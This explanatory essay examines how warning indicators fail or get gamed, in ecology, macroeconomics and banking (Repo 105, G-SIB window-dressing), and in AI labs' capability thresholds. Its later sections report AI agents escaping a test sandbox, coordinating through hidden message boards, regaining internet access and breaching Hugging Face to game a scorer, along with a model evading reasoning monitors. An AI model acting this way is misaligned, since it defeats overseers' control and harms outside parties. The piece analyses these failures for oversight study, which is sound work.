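Critical slowing down is too unreliable to be the only alarm for an unfamiliar system. In Boettiger and Hastings's tests, rising variance, a sign of critical slowing down, detected between 5% and 25% of approaching tipping points at a false-alarm rate of about 5%. At a similar false-alarm rate, a simple model based on American banks' accounts detected 89% of the failures that occurred within the next year. Predicting bank failures is a different and probably easier task, but the model also had the advantage of using measures chosen for banks.

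Using the sign also requires enough theory to know that the system has a tipping point, that the system is approaching it slowly, and which variable will show the change. Scheffer and colleagues claimed only that the signals could help people judge whether a transition is becoming more likely if they already have reason to suspect one. They wrote that its timing would remain hard to predict.

When those conditions hold, the most trustworthy method is probably to disturb the system slightly and measure how well it recovers. This avoids guessing whether the natural shocks have changed. EPRI similarly suggests that grid operators track how far the voltage moves after each switching action, although this measures the size of the response rather than the speed of recovery. A worsening response would be a good reason to investigate or take an easy precaution, but a steady one would be little evidence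 about the risk from a sudden shock.

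## What happens when an indicator is acted on or gamed

Unlike a lake monitored by ecologists, banks, investors and governments react to indicators, which can spoil an indicator's record in three ways. Acting on a warning may prevent the failure, so the warning looks false. A policy that relies on a relationship between two figures may change that relationship. And people whose bonuses or capital requirements depend on a reading may find a way to improve the reading without improving what it measures.

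### Warnings that prevent the failure

The sociologist Robert Merton pointed out in 1936 that a public prediction becomes part of the situation it describes and can therefore change the outcome. This can greatly distort an indicator's score. In the earlier example of 10,000 periods with failures in 12% of them, the indicator gave 1,080 correct alarms, 880 false ones and 120 misses, so its precision was 55%. Suppose people now respond to every alarm and prevent half of the failures that would have followed. Only 540 alarms are then followed by a failure, so precision appears to fall to 28%, and the detection rate from 90% to 82%. If the response always worked, every remaining failure would be a miss and the indicator would look worthless. An analyst who took those figures at face value might switch it off, and the failures that the response had been preventing would return.

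The problem arises only when the response can prevent the event itself. Stopping traffic onto the Baltimore bridge saved drivers but did not stop the ship, so nobody doubts that the pilots' warning was right. Sometimes a prevented failure leaves physical evidence. Cracks at similar plants led to an inspection of the Davis-Besse reactor, and no accident followed. The hole in the reactor lid shows that the danger was real, although a strict scorer would record a false alarm.

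When there are many cases, researchers can compare alarms that people acted on with similar alarms that they ignored, ideally where chance decided which ones were acted on. Recessions are too rare for this comparison, so anyone who thinks policy averted one has to argue from timing and from what happened elsewhere.

### Whether policy averted a recession after 2022

The American yield curve inverted in 2022 and no recession followed. If policy averted one, the record should show that policymakers eased before the recession was due, that lending, hiring and orders weakened until the easing came and then recovered, and that countries that did less fared worse. If the signal failed, the record should show that the economy kept growing without help, and the same false alarm might well have appeared in countries with different policies.

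The timing of the Federal Reserve's interest rate cuts makes it less likely that they averted a recession. The Federal Reserve kept raising its main rate until July 2023 and did not cut it until September 2024, 22 months after the ten-year rate fell below the three-month rate. Earlier recessions all began within 17 months of such a fall.

Other policies came soon enough. In March 2023 the government protected all of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, and the Federal Reserve offered banks emergency loans against their bonds. Neither was a response to the yield curve, but together they may have prevented a wider run. Crediting them with averting a recession would require a believable estimate that the economy would have shrunk without them.

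Evidence from other countries suggests that the signal failed. Chen found that the yield curve inverted in seven of eight rich countries without recessions consistently following, and it is unlikely that so many governments all did just enough to prevent one. Investors may also have been expecting only lower inflation, and American inflation did fall from about 9% in mid-2022 to about 3% a year later. If so, the curve was a good forecast of inflation that economists misread as a forecast of recession.

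The argument that policy averted a recession is stronger for the summer of 2024, when the yield curve was still inverted and unemployment had been rising. The Federal Reserve cut its rate by one percentage point between September and December, and unemployment stopped rising that autumn. But rate cuts usually take a year or more to have their full effect, so they probably don't explain much of such a quick recovery.

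### When policy changes the relationship

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do. A change in policy therefore changes their behavior, and so "will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". Economists call this the *Lucas critique*.

The usual example is the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be lower when inflation is higher. Suppose unemployment is normally 6%, and falls by half a point for every point of unexpected inflation, because employers hire more when prices rise faster than the wages they have agreed to pay. If people expect 2% inflation and get 4%, unemployment falls to 5%. A government that knows only these past figures might accept permanent 4% inflation to keep unemployment at 5%. Once people expect 4%, unemployment goes back to 6%, but inflation is still 4%. In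 1975 the United States had inflation of about 9% and unemployment of 8.5%, though a jump in oil prices was partly responsible.

An indicator can therefore have an excellent record and still mislead the first government that builds a policy on it. Testing it on past data won't reveal the problem, because those data predate the policy. BMO describes a similar change in the yield curve. It says the curve now inverts more easily partly because the Federal Reserve's inflation target reassured investors, which changed what a given spread meant.

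Some econometricians doubt that the Lucas critique explains many real failures. They argue that when a policy change breaks a forecasting model, the change usually exposes a mistake already in the model. Either way, anyone relying on an indicator should retest it after a major policy change and give less weight to its record from before the change.

### When people improve the reading alone

Nobody in the Phillips curve example was trying to influence a statistic. *Goodhart's law*, which the British economist Charles Goodhart proposed in the 1970s, also covers cases where people try to do so. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy, 2023) quotes a version in which a statistical pattern tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) stresses that the pattern may have been genuine. It depended on the institutions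 of the time, and using it for control changes those institutions.

In the 1970s, the Bank of England tried to restrain lending by penalizing banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. Banks instead helped companies borrow directly from investors and guaranteed the debt. The borrowing continued, but it no longer showed up in the banks' deposits. After the government dropped the penalty in June 1980, much of this borrowing returned to the banks, and the main measure of the money supply jumped by about 5% in a month.

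The American psychologist Donald Campbell described a second harm in *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (1979). He wrote that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor.

Safety bonuses at three nuclear plants of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, both distorted the injury figures and harmed workers. A contractor there collected more than $2.5 million in bonuses after its safety manager, Walter Cardin, kept more than 80 injuries, including broken bones, from being properly recorded. Some of the injured workers got proper treatment late or not at all. A jury convicted Cardin of fraud in 2012, and he was sentenced to six and a half years in prison.

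An organization can game an indicator without lying if the counting rules leave some failures out. An online service that promises 99.9% uptime can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, but many contracts don't count maintenance that the company announces in advance. Similarly, Britain's official rail figures did not count a train as canceled if the operator canceled it by 10 pm the evening before. In 2022 TransPennine Express, an operator in northern England that was short of crew, canceled large numbers of trains this way. The official reliability figures therefore showed only part of the disruption to its passengers.

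### Banks that shrink for the reporting date

The investment bank Lehman Brothers gamed its *leverage*, the ratio of a bank's assets to its owners' capital. By 2007 investors were pressing investment banks to reduce this ratio, but many of Lehman's real-estate assets were hard to sell without a large loss. The bankruptcy court appointed the lawyer Anton Valukas to investigate Lehman's collapse, and his *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010) describes how the bank gamed the ratio.

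Banks routinely borrow cash for a few days in a *repo*, handing over bonds and promising to buy them back. Normally the bonds stay on the borrower's balance sheet, along with the debt. In transactions it called Repo 105, Lehman handed over at least $105 of bonds for every $100 of cash and treated the deal as a sale because of the extra $5. It then used the cash to pay off other debts, which lowered both its reported assets and its reported debts. A few days into the new quarter, it borrowed again to buy the bonds back. The table gives the effect on *net leverage*, Lehman's preferred version of the ratio, which leaves out some low-risk assets.

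| Quarter ending | Assets removed | Reported net leverage | Net leverage with those assets included |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Repo 105 cost more than ordinary borrowing, and a former financial controller told Valukas that its only purpose was to shrink the balance sheet. Investors, rating agencies, regulators and Lehman's own board did not know about it. But the corrected leverage ratio also fell by about four points over these six months, so Lehman did reduce its leverage, though from a higher level than it reported. The correct figures would have shown a weaker bank, but not necessarily one that would be bankrupt by September.

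Lehman was hiding assets from investors. Other banks have shrunk at reporting dates to reduce the capital that regulators require. Since 2016, regulators have required extra capital from the banks whose failure would most damage the world's financial system. They score each bank on 13 indicators and sort the scores into bands. Moving up a band raises a bank's required capital by 0.5% to 1% of its risk-weighted assets. The scores use year-end figures, so a bank near the edge of a band can gain a lot by shrinking for a few days.

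Trading also slows at the end of December for reasons unrelated to gaming, which makes gaming hard to measure. In *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024) therefore compared banks close to a band's edge with banks further away, before and after the surcharge began, using data on 70 large banks from 2010 to 2022. The two groups behaved similarly before 2016. Afterwards, the banks near an edge cut their year-end derivatives contracts by significantly more.

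Naylor and colleagues conclude that the surcharge caused about half of the year-end fall in these contracts, or €30 trillion. This is about 5% of the world total by face value, which is far more than the money at risk. Such contracts make up less than 7% of a bank's score. The evidence for repos was similar but weaker.

According to earlier research, up to 13 European banks faced lower capital requirements between 2014 and 2020 than their figures at neighboring quarter-ends would have implied, and three avoided the surcharge list altogether. The Bank for International Settlements notes that the scores are relative, so when one bank artificially lowers its score, other banks' scores rise.

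A banking industry group, the IIF (2024), denies that there is robust evidence of such behavior. Seasonal trading, the obvious alternative explanation, seems unlikely to account for the result because it should affect banks on both sides of the comparison. It could do so only if it changed after 2016 mainly for banks that happened to be near an edge.

### Banks' own estimates of risk

*Risk-weighted* capital rules require banks to hold less capital against safer assets. Under an 8% rule, a bank needs $4 of capital for a $100 loan with a risk weight of 50%, but only $2 if the weight is 25%. International rules agreed in 2004 let large banks calculate many of these weights with their own models, so a bank could reduce its requirement by estimating that its borrowers were less likely to default.

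The economists Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig tested this in Germany, where banks moved their loans to the new system in stages. For loans under the new system, the banks' estimated default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point below the actual rates. Yet the banks charged higher interest on these loans, so their loan officers seem to have known about the risk missing from the models.

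If the risk weights were unreliable, risk-weighted capital should have been a poor guide to which banks would fail in 2008. Economists at the Bank of England tested this on about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. During the crisis, 37 of them failed or needed government help. Their risk-weighted capital ratios before the crisis did not differ significantly from the survivors'. Their simple ratios of capital to total assets did differ, and were 1.2 percentage points lower on average. The market value of a bank's shares relative to its assets had about ten times the explanatory power of the official risk-weighted measure.

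The result was reversed for some 8,500 mostly small American banks, of which 442 failed. Among these banks, the risk-weighted ratio helped predict failure but the simple ratio did not. This may be because American banks already faced a limit on the simple ratio. Limiting the amount of assets a bank can hold gives it a reason to choose riskier ones, and the simple ratio doesn't measure that risk. If this is the reason, each ratio may have worked worse where regulators relied on it. Another possible explanation is that small banks' risks are easier to estimate, so these results don't show that simple ratios are always better.

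The timing also suggests gaming. In another test, risk-weighted ratios from the end of 2005 helped predict which banks would get into trouble, but ratios from the end of 2006 did not. The reverse was true of the simple ratio. Banks may have begun adjusting their risk weights once they came under stress, when supervisors most need accurate ratios.

### How to detect gaming

One way to check whether banks are responding to a limit is to look for *bunching* just inside it. Suppose stricter rules begin at $100 billion in assets. If banks ignore the limit, about as many should have between $98 billion and $100 billion as between $100 billion and $102 billion. If 12 of the 15 banks between $98 billion and $102 billion are below the limit, the probability of at least that many being there by chance is about 2%. Some may really have stayed smaller, which could be what the regulator wanted, so an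 investigator still has to find out whether the risk changed along with the figure.

Checking for gaming on reporting dates requires a different comparison, between the reading on the day and the readings just before and after. Naylor and colleagues cite an estimate that European banks' repos fall by about 12.5% in the last few days of a quarter. They also cite evidence that the fall is larger where banks report a single day's figure than where they report a daily average, which is what gaming would produce. Cutting repos by 12.5% for the last four days of a 90-day quarter lowers the daily average by only about 0.6%, so a bank that reports the average gains little by doing so. Outsiders could not have made this check on Lehman, because they saw only its quarter-end figures.

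It also helps to compare the measure that people are judged on with a related one that nobody rewards. In Germany, defaults and interest rates showed that the risk estimates were too low. At a construction site, an investigator could compare recorded injuries with medical claims, which a safety manager has less control over. The comparison only works if the two measures moved together before the incentive began. Even then, a gap between them doesn't prove dishonesty. The injury rate at BP's Texas City refinery, for example, could have improved honestly while the danger of an explosion remained. Either way, the gap is a warning that the rewarded measure no longer tracks what it used to. But if managers start to reward the second measure, people may start gaming it too.

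### Making gaming harder

Measuring without warning is an old way to prevent gaming. From 1869, American national banks had to report their accounts on dates that officials did not announce in advance, to stop banks from tidying up their books. The filings are still known as "call reports" for this reason. However, a surprise date can catch a sound bank on an unusual day, and banks have to be able to produce accurate figures at any time.

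Averaging over many days avoids relying on one date but costs more to report. In the United States, the Federal Reserve has proposed using averages for several of the figures behind the surcharge. SIFMA's *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rule*, a response from the securities industry, asks for monthly rather than daily readings of derivatives. Banks periodically cancel contracts that offset each other, and SIFMA argues that daily figures would include many contracts that are about to be cancelled. The concern is reasonable, but banks that know the monthly dates in advance could shrink before each one, although doing so twelve times a year would be more expensive than doing so once.

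Averaging could also affect customers. *Basel war on window-dressing may smooth liquidity, at a price* suggests that it could make year-end repo markets steadier but leave banks with less capacity to trade. The international committee that designed the surcharge nevertheless adopted measures against year-end shrinkage in October 2026, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Basel Committee finalises measures to address window-dressing in the G-SIB framework* (2026). EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported on 1 December that the Federal Reserve was preparing to complete its own surcharge rules.

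Using several measures can help because anyone gaming them has to manipulate more than one. In Hennessy's mathematical analysis, averaging the predictions of several models reduces the cost of manipulation. A statistician who ignores that cost chooses a model that is worse for society. But the surcharge uses 13 indicators, and banks still found it worthwhile to cut derivatives. More measures also mean more paperwork and more places to hide something. British banks' regulatory returns had about 150 entries in 1974 and more than 7,500 by 2012.

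Outside auditors can see records that the public can't, but this helps only if they act on what they see. Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, knew about Repo 105, and a Lehman employee raised it with the auditor. Valukas found enough evidence for a plausible claim that Ernst & Young had been negligent, partly because it did not tell the board's audit committee. Government bank examiners have a better record. Correia and colleagues found that failing banks often corrected their accounts just after an examination. Examiners can order a correction and don't depend on the bank to hire them again, but they are expensive and visit only occasionally, so a bank can still report false figures for months between visits.

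## AI capability thresholds and their record so far

AI companies mostly choose their own thresholds, run their own tests and judge the results themselves, whereas bank supervisors can send in examiners who correct a bank's figures. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that had adopted similar policies by early 2026. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require leading developers to publish a framework, but each company still writes its own.

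### From threat to safeguard

A safety framework starts with a threat, sets a threshold for it, and names tests that might show when a model has crossed that threshold. People at the company then judge the evidence and decide which safeguards to apply. In OpenAI's rules on cyberattacks, for example, the threat is that criminals or hostile states could use a model to break into important computer systems, or that the model could do so without instructions.

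OpenAI has two thresholds for this threat, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defines. A model is High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human help.
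- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI uses tests as proxies for both thresholds, since neither is defined as a test score. For High, it uses hacking puzzles and a set of real flaws in web applications. For Critical, it has the model spend days searching widely used software for flaws and trying to turn them into working attacks. Outside testers add their own results, and OpenAI then decides which threshold, if any, the model has reached. A High model needs stronger safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

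That decision takes much more judgment than applying the American rule on bank capital, which depends only on whether a bank's ratio is above 2%. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, because they could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger required, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company has since asked for an overall argument about what a model can do. This is more flexible, but it makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a model should have been judged to have crossed a threshold.

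The table compares the three companies' rules. OpenAI's column shows the version the company used for its 2026 decisions. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting that version.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and loss of control |
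| Thresholds | High and Critical | One for each danger, but two for chemical and biological weapons | Critical levels, with lower tracked levels for some dangers |
| Main response | Safeguards before release at High, and also during development at Critical | Firm safeguards against weapons; mostly public goals and risk reports for the rest | Tighter security, and a safety review before outside release |

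Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is the only one of the three with a formal system of *alert thresholds*. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets them below each critical level, to give warning when a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. Experts then assess how close the model is and plan a response. If they think it is still far away and the risk is acceptable, they may raise the alert threshold. This is reasonable if the old threshold was too sensitive, but a company could also raise a threshold that had given a correct warning, so the reasons for each change matter a great deal.

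In April 2026 Google added *tracked capability levels*, which mark capabilities that could already cause significant but less severe harm and that call for proportionate safeguards of their own. Alert thresholds, by contrast, warn that severe harm may soon become possible. One tracked level covers weapons, and the other covers models that can understand their situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, another GovAI commentary, welcomes Google's decision to respond earlier but criticizes the second definition as vague because Google does not specify which tests would show that a model had reached that level.

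### The case for if-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who later led the development of Anthropic's current policy, set out the general argument in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model gains a particular dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company delays the model. The promise places little burden on the company until the danger is real, so people who disagree about when it will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. It also gives engineers a reason to start building safeguards early.

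Anthropic also hoped that its policy would force it to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, that competitors would copy the policy, and that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic says the first two hopes were largely fulfilled. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within months. But the thresholds did little to build agreement about the risks, because it was often unclear whether a model had crossed one.

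The argument assumes that a company can recognize when it has reached a threshold and carry out its promised response in time. It also assumes that the company will keep its promise even if a competitor has not made the same one. The first version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to depart from it only in an extreme emergency. The second version let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar option in 2025, on the condition that overall risk did not rise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

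### The alarms of 2025

Anthropic was the first of the three to apply stronger safeguards because of a threshold. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections, which include better security against theft of the model and filters that block help with weapons. The company could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, though it had not established that the model had done so. It had already done some of the necessary work, so it could apply the protections on the day of release.

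About a week earlier, Anthropic had excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the security standard it was about to apply. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from many people getting around the filters. That may be right, but changing a requirement just before it takes effect makes it harder to tell whether the company met the original one.

Nine months later, it was unclear whether the alarm had been correct. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial also had ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that companies have more powerful models before the results arrive. The precaution still makes sense under the cost rule, because Anthropic describes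 the cost as reasonable and the possible loss is enormous.

OpenAI gave more advance warning. In June 2025 it announced that its models were approaching the High threshold for biology, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). About a month later it released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High in that area, with stronger safeguards. It did so as a precaution, without definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. The warning was partly an announcement, because OpenAI knew its own release plans and later made the rating itself. Similarly, a bank's worst rating partly predicts what its supervisors will do next.

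Google DeepMind's alarms are closer to ordinary forecasts, because each one concerns a critical level that the current model has not reached. In spring 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, and it responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards. In August, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro that November, it still placed the model above the alert threshold for cyberattacks but below the critical level. The first cyber alarm was false if we count only the time up to the next full assessment, but it might still prove correct over a longer period. The early work on safeguards would have been useful in either case.

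### Cyber thresholds in early 2026

In December 2025 OpenAI warned that its coming models might reach the High threshold for cyberattacks, and in February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as the first to do so. Safety experts agreed with that rating but soon accused OpenAI of leaving out promised protections against a model that deceives its developers or works against them during heavy internal use. OpenAI replied that it had promised these protections only for High models that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability.

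Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. In tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. It gave access to a limited group of partners, many of them responsible for important software, so that they could find and fix flaws first.

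Anthropic withheld its best model largely because of the risk of cyberattacks. Its *System Card* (2026) notes that the company's safety policy did not require this, as the policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Earlier versions of the policy listed cyber operations as a capability under assessment, but Anthropic removed that reference on 24 February, the day an early version of the model went into use and six weeks before the company withheld it. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have decided such attacks were unlikely to be catastrophic.

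A strict scorer would count this as a miss for the thresholds, although the company's tests gave a warning and its managers acted on it. The decision is good evidence that Anthropic was willing to give up revenue for safety, but weaker evidence of what it will do next time, because the policy doesn't require it to make the same choice.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, two OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No one had told them to. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype it never meant to release. OpenAI had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full abilities. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's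 servers and also read 956 passwords and other secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI had published its rating of Sol on 9 July, two days before the breach began. It rated the model High but not Critical, because Sol had found promising flaws in well-protected software without turning any of them into a complete attack. Similarly, in tests by the security company Irregular, Sol had solved 19 of 197 challenges involving unknown flaws, but none of the nine hardest. By the formula for short records, zero successes in nine attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 28%. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also tested Sol before its release. OpenAI reported that Sol completed a 32-step attack on one simulated company network in 7 of 10 attempts, but never finished the attack on a second, better-protected network. The institute cautioned that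 its simulations were simpler and smaller than real company networks.

The breach doesn't prove that Sol's rating was wrong, because the prototype carried out most of it. Sol's agents (copies of the model that each carry out a task over many steps) reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private test data. The more important gap is in the prototype's rating. In September OpenAI described a later model as the first it had designated Critical, so it had not given the prototype that rating, even after the breach.

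Several experts thought OpenAI should have rated the models Critical. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models…* (2026), Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that a plain reading of the rules made them Critical. He also saw room for dispute, since the definition refers to flaws of every severity and the ones the models used might not have been severe enough. But that wording appears in only one of the definition's two conditions. The other depends on whether Hugging Face was a well-protected target and whether the attack was of a new kind. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating.

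The operational warnings were much clearer than the rating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble back to 12 May, when an agent in training left a message for others in a shared software service. Agents that were supposed to work separately began using the service as a message board. In late May an internal team noticed the messages and saw agents accessing the internet when they should not have been able to.

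On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the agents' activity, and the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the shared service failed because of the agents' heavy use. OpenAI took it offline, removed the exposed passwords and rebuilt it. CyberScoop reports that testing resumed on 7 July. By 8 July, the agents had a new message board and had regained access to the internet. The breach of Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July.

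The lead time was about six weeks from the first staff observations and 14 days from the monitoring alarm. The response could have taken a day or less, since OpenAI began stopping the tests the same day another alarm sounded on 19 July. As with Silicon Valley Bank, an alarm based on the formal rating gave no warning of the failure, though people inside the organization had seen relevant problems well before it.

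Nobody knew on 27 June that a breach would follow, and judging that day's decision fairly would require knowing how often such alarms are followed by a breach. Even so, the cost rule favored stopping, because a pause would delay an internal test by only a few days, whereas agents with unauthorized access could do great damage. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although another team had seen it in May. They repaired the service, much as the staff at Davis-Besse kept changing clogged filters, and the agents soon found another way around the restrictions.

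The agents were also partly trying to game the test. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarizes an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which found that the agents already knew how to produce the test's answers without solving the problems. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it accept those answers. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

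Looking back, OpenAI also found that cheating and unauthorized messages had become more common during one of the prototype's training runs, and that training had sometimes rewarded the cheating. The rate of such behavior might be a useful leading indicator. But OpenAI measured it with a monitor it had improved using lessons from the incident, so the rise may have been much harder to see in June.

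Capability thresholds are poorly suited to this kind of failure. Companies often assess a model shortly before release, but the prototype was never going to be released. Google's rules likewise require a full assessment before a new model's first outside release, and require misuse safeguards only for outside use. The prototype's abilities, persistence and willingness to break rules all mattered, as did the weakness of its enclosure. Sol's system card did contain a warning about behavior, reporting that the model went beyond what its users intended more often than its predecessor did, though still rarely. A cyber threshold does not measure that behavior.

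Axios reported that, after the breach, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. These cases suggest that such failures were more common than companies had assumed, and that some companies had missed earlier ones because nobody was looking for them.

### Astra and the first Critical rating

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for its unreleased model Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

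OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a benchmark in which models build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently published flaws. Astra again did much better than Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, Astra discovered unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks, which Sol had not managed.

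Astra probably had much the same abilities at the notice as at the rating, and OpenAI needed the 25 days in between to confirm them, so that gap is not lead time in the usual sense. The 27 days between the notice and the release are a more useful figure for the public.

OpenAI did slow down, but it had already begun to do so because of the Hugging Face breach:

- After the breach, it paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's.
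- In August it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements.
- It held back a large training run until 28 August, when the requirements were in place.
- On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

OpenAI's written rule was to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company restarted its large training run four days before it rated Astra Critical, so the rating did not stop that run. To its credit, OpenAI had acted on the possibility of a Critical rating instead of waiting for certainty. But the breach and the threshold crossing came within weeks of each other, so nobody can tell how much work OpenAI would have paused because of the threshold alone.

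Astra's safeguards at release included limited access to its strongest hacking abilities and automatic monitors that could interrupt suspicious activity. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. Astra also never tried to cheat in a simulation based on the July incident, while Sol tried in 56% of the tests. But one of the monitors' main sources of evidence, the model's written reasoning, had become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could control this reasoning better than Sol could. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to.

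### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Anthropic originally promised not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 of its policy, published on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

Anthropic's main argument was that the overall danger depends on every developer, so if a careful company pauses while its competitors continue, the least careful ones may set the pace. The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic added that no single company could provide some of the safeguards it might need later. A RAND report, for example, had found that protecting a model against the most capable governments was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.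 Ambiguous test results and the lack of government action made it harder still to persuade others to stop at the same time. Williams and Freund give another reason, that a company that would be harmed by pausing has an incentive not to declare that it has crossed a threshold.

The policy still contains two commitments to delay. Both concern models that could automate or greatly accelerate AI research:

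1. If Anthropic has a clear lead with such a model, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control.
2. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument about their own models, it will delay until it matches their safeguards.

Neither commitment covers the case Anthropic worries about most, in which a less careful competitor is close behind. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't promise to. It has also revised the definition of the research threshold twice since February, in April and in July, when it said the threshold had proved difficult to put into practice. Such changes may improve the threshold, but outsiders cannot assess how reliably it gives warning while its definition keeps changing.

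Williams and Freund's first reaction was negative, because they thought dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the public that the company took the danger seriously, while a report admitting high risk alongside a release would attract much less attention. They also expected some people to lose trust in Anthropic's other promises, and feared that competitors would weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. They argued that if the real problem is competition, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Anthropic is also largely "grading its own homework", since it sets most of its new goals and judges its own progress.

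On balance, they came to defend the change. They had never thought a pause likely, and the escape clause already made it conditional. They preferred an honest statement of what the company will do to a promise it would break or argue its way around. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards and began publishing regular risk reports, which cover some models that it uses only internally. After the Hugging Face breach, those reports look more valuable than they did in February.

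Their defense is persuasive if the old commitment would have failed when tested. No one can know whether it would have, because Anthropic removed it before it forced a pause. The company withheld Mythos Preview soon afterwards, but limiting the sale of one model is much easier than stopping development while competitors continue.

### Alarms, lead times and responses

Nobody can date the moment a model acquires an ability, so the table measures lead time from each alarm to the next dated event it concerned, such as a rating, a release or a breach.

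| Alarm | What followed | Lead time | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro reaches Google's cyber alert threshold | Gemini 3 Pro still below the critical level in November | None to measure by then | More frequent tests and faster work on safeguards |
| May 2025: Anthropic cannot rule out that Claude Opus 4 has crossed its weapons threshold | Evidence still ambiguous in February 2026 | None before release | Stronger safeguards from the day of release |
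| June 2025: OpenAI warns that its models are nearing High in biology | First High rating in July | About a month | Stronger safeguards at release |
| December 2025: OpenAI warns that its models may reach High in cyberattacks | First High rating in February 2026 | About two months | New cyber safeguards, with a dispute over protections during internal use |
| By April 2026: tests show Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities | Anthropic cancels general release | Alarm came before any general release | Access for selected partners only |
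| Late May 2026: OpenAI staff see agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | Hugging Face breach on 11 July | About six weeks | Tests continue |
| 27 June 2026: monitoring alarm at OpenAI | Hugging Face breach | 14 days | Staff on call let the test continue |
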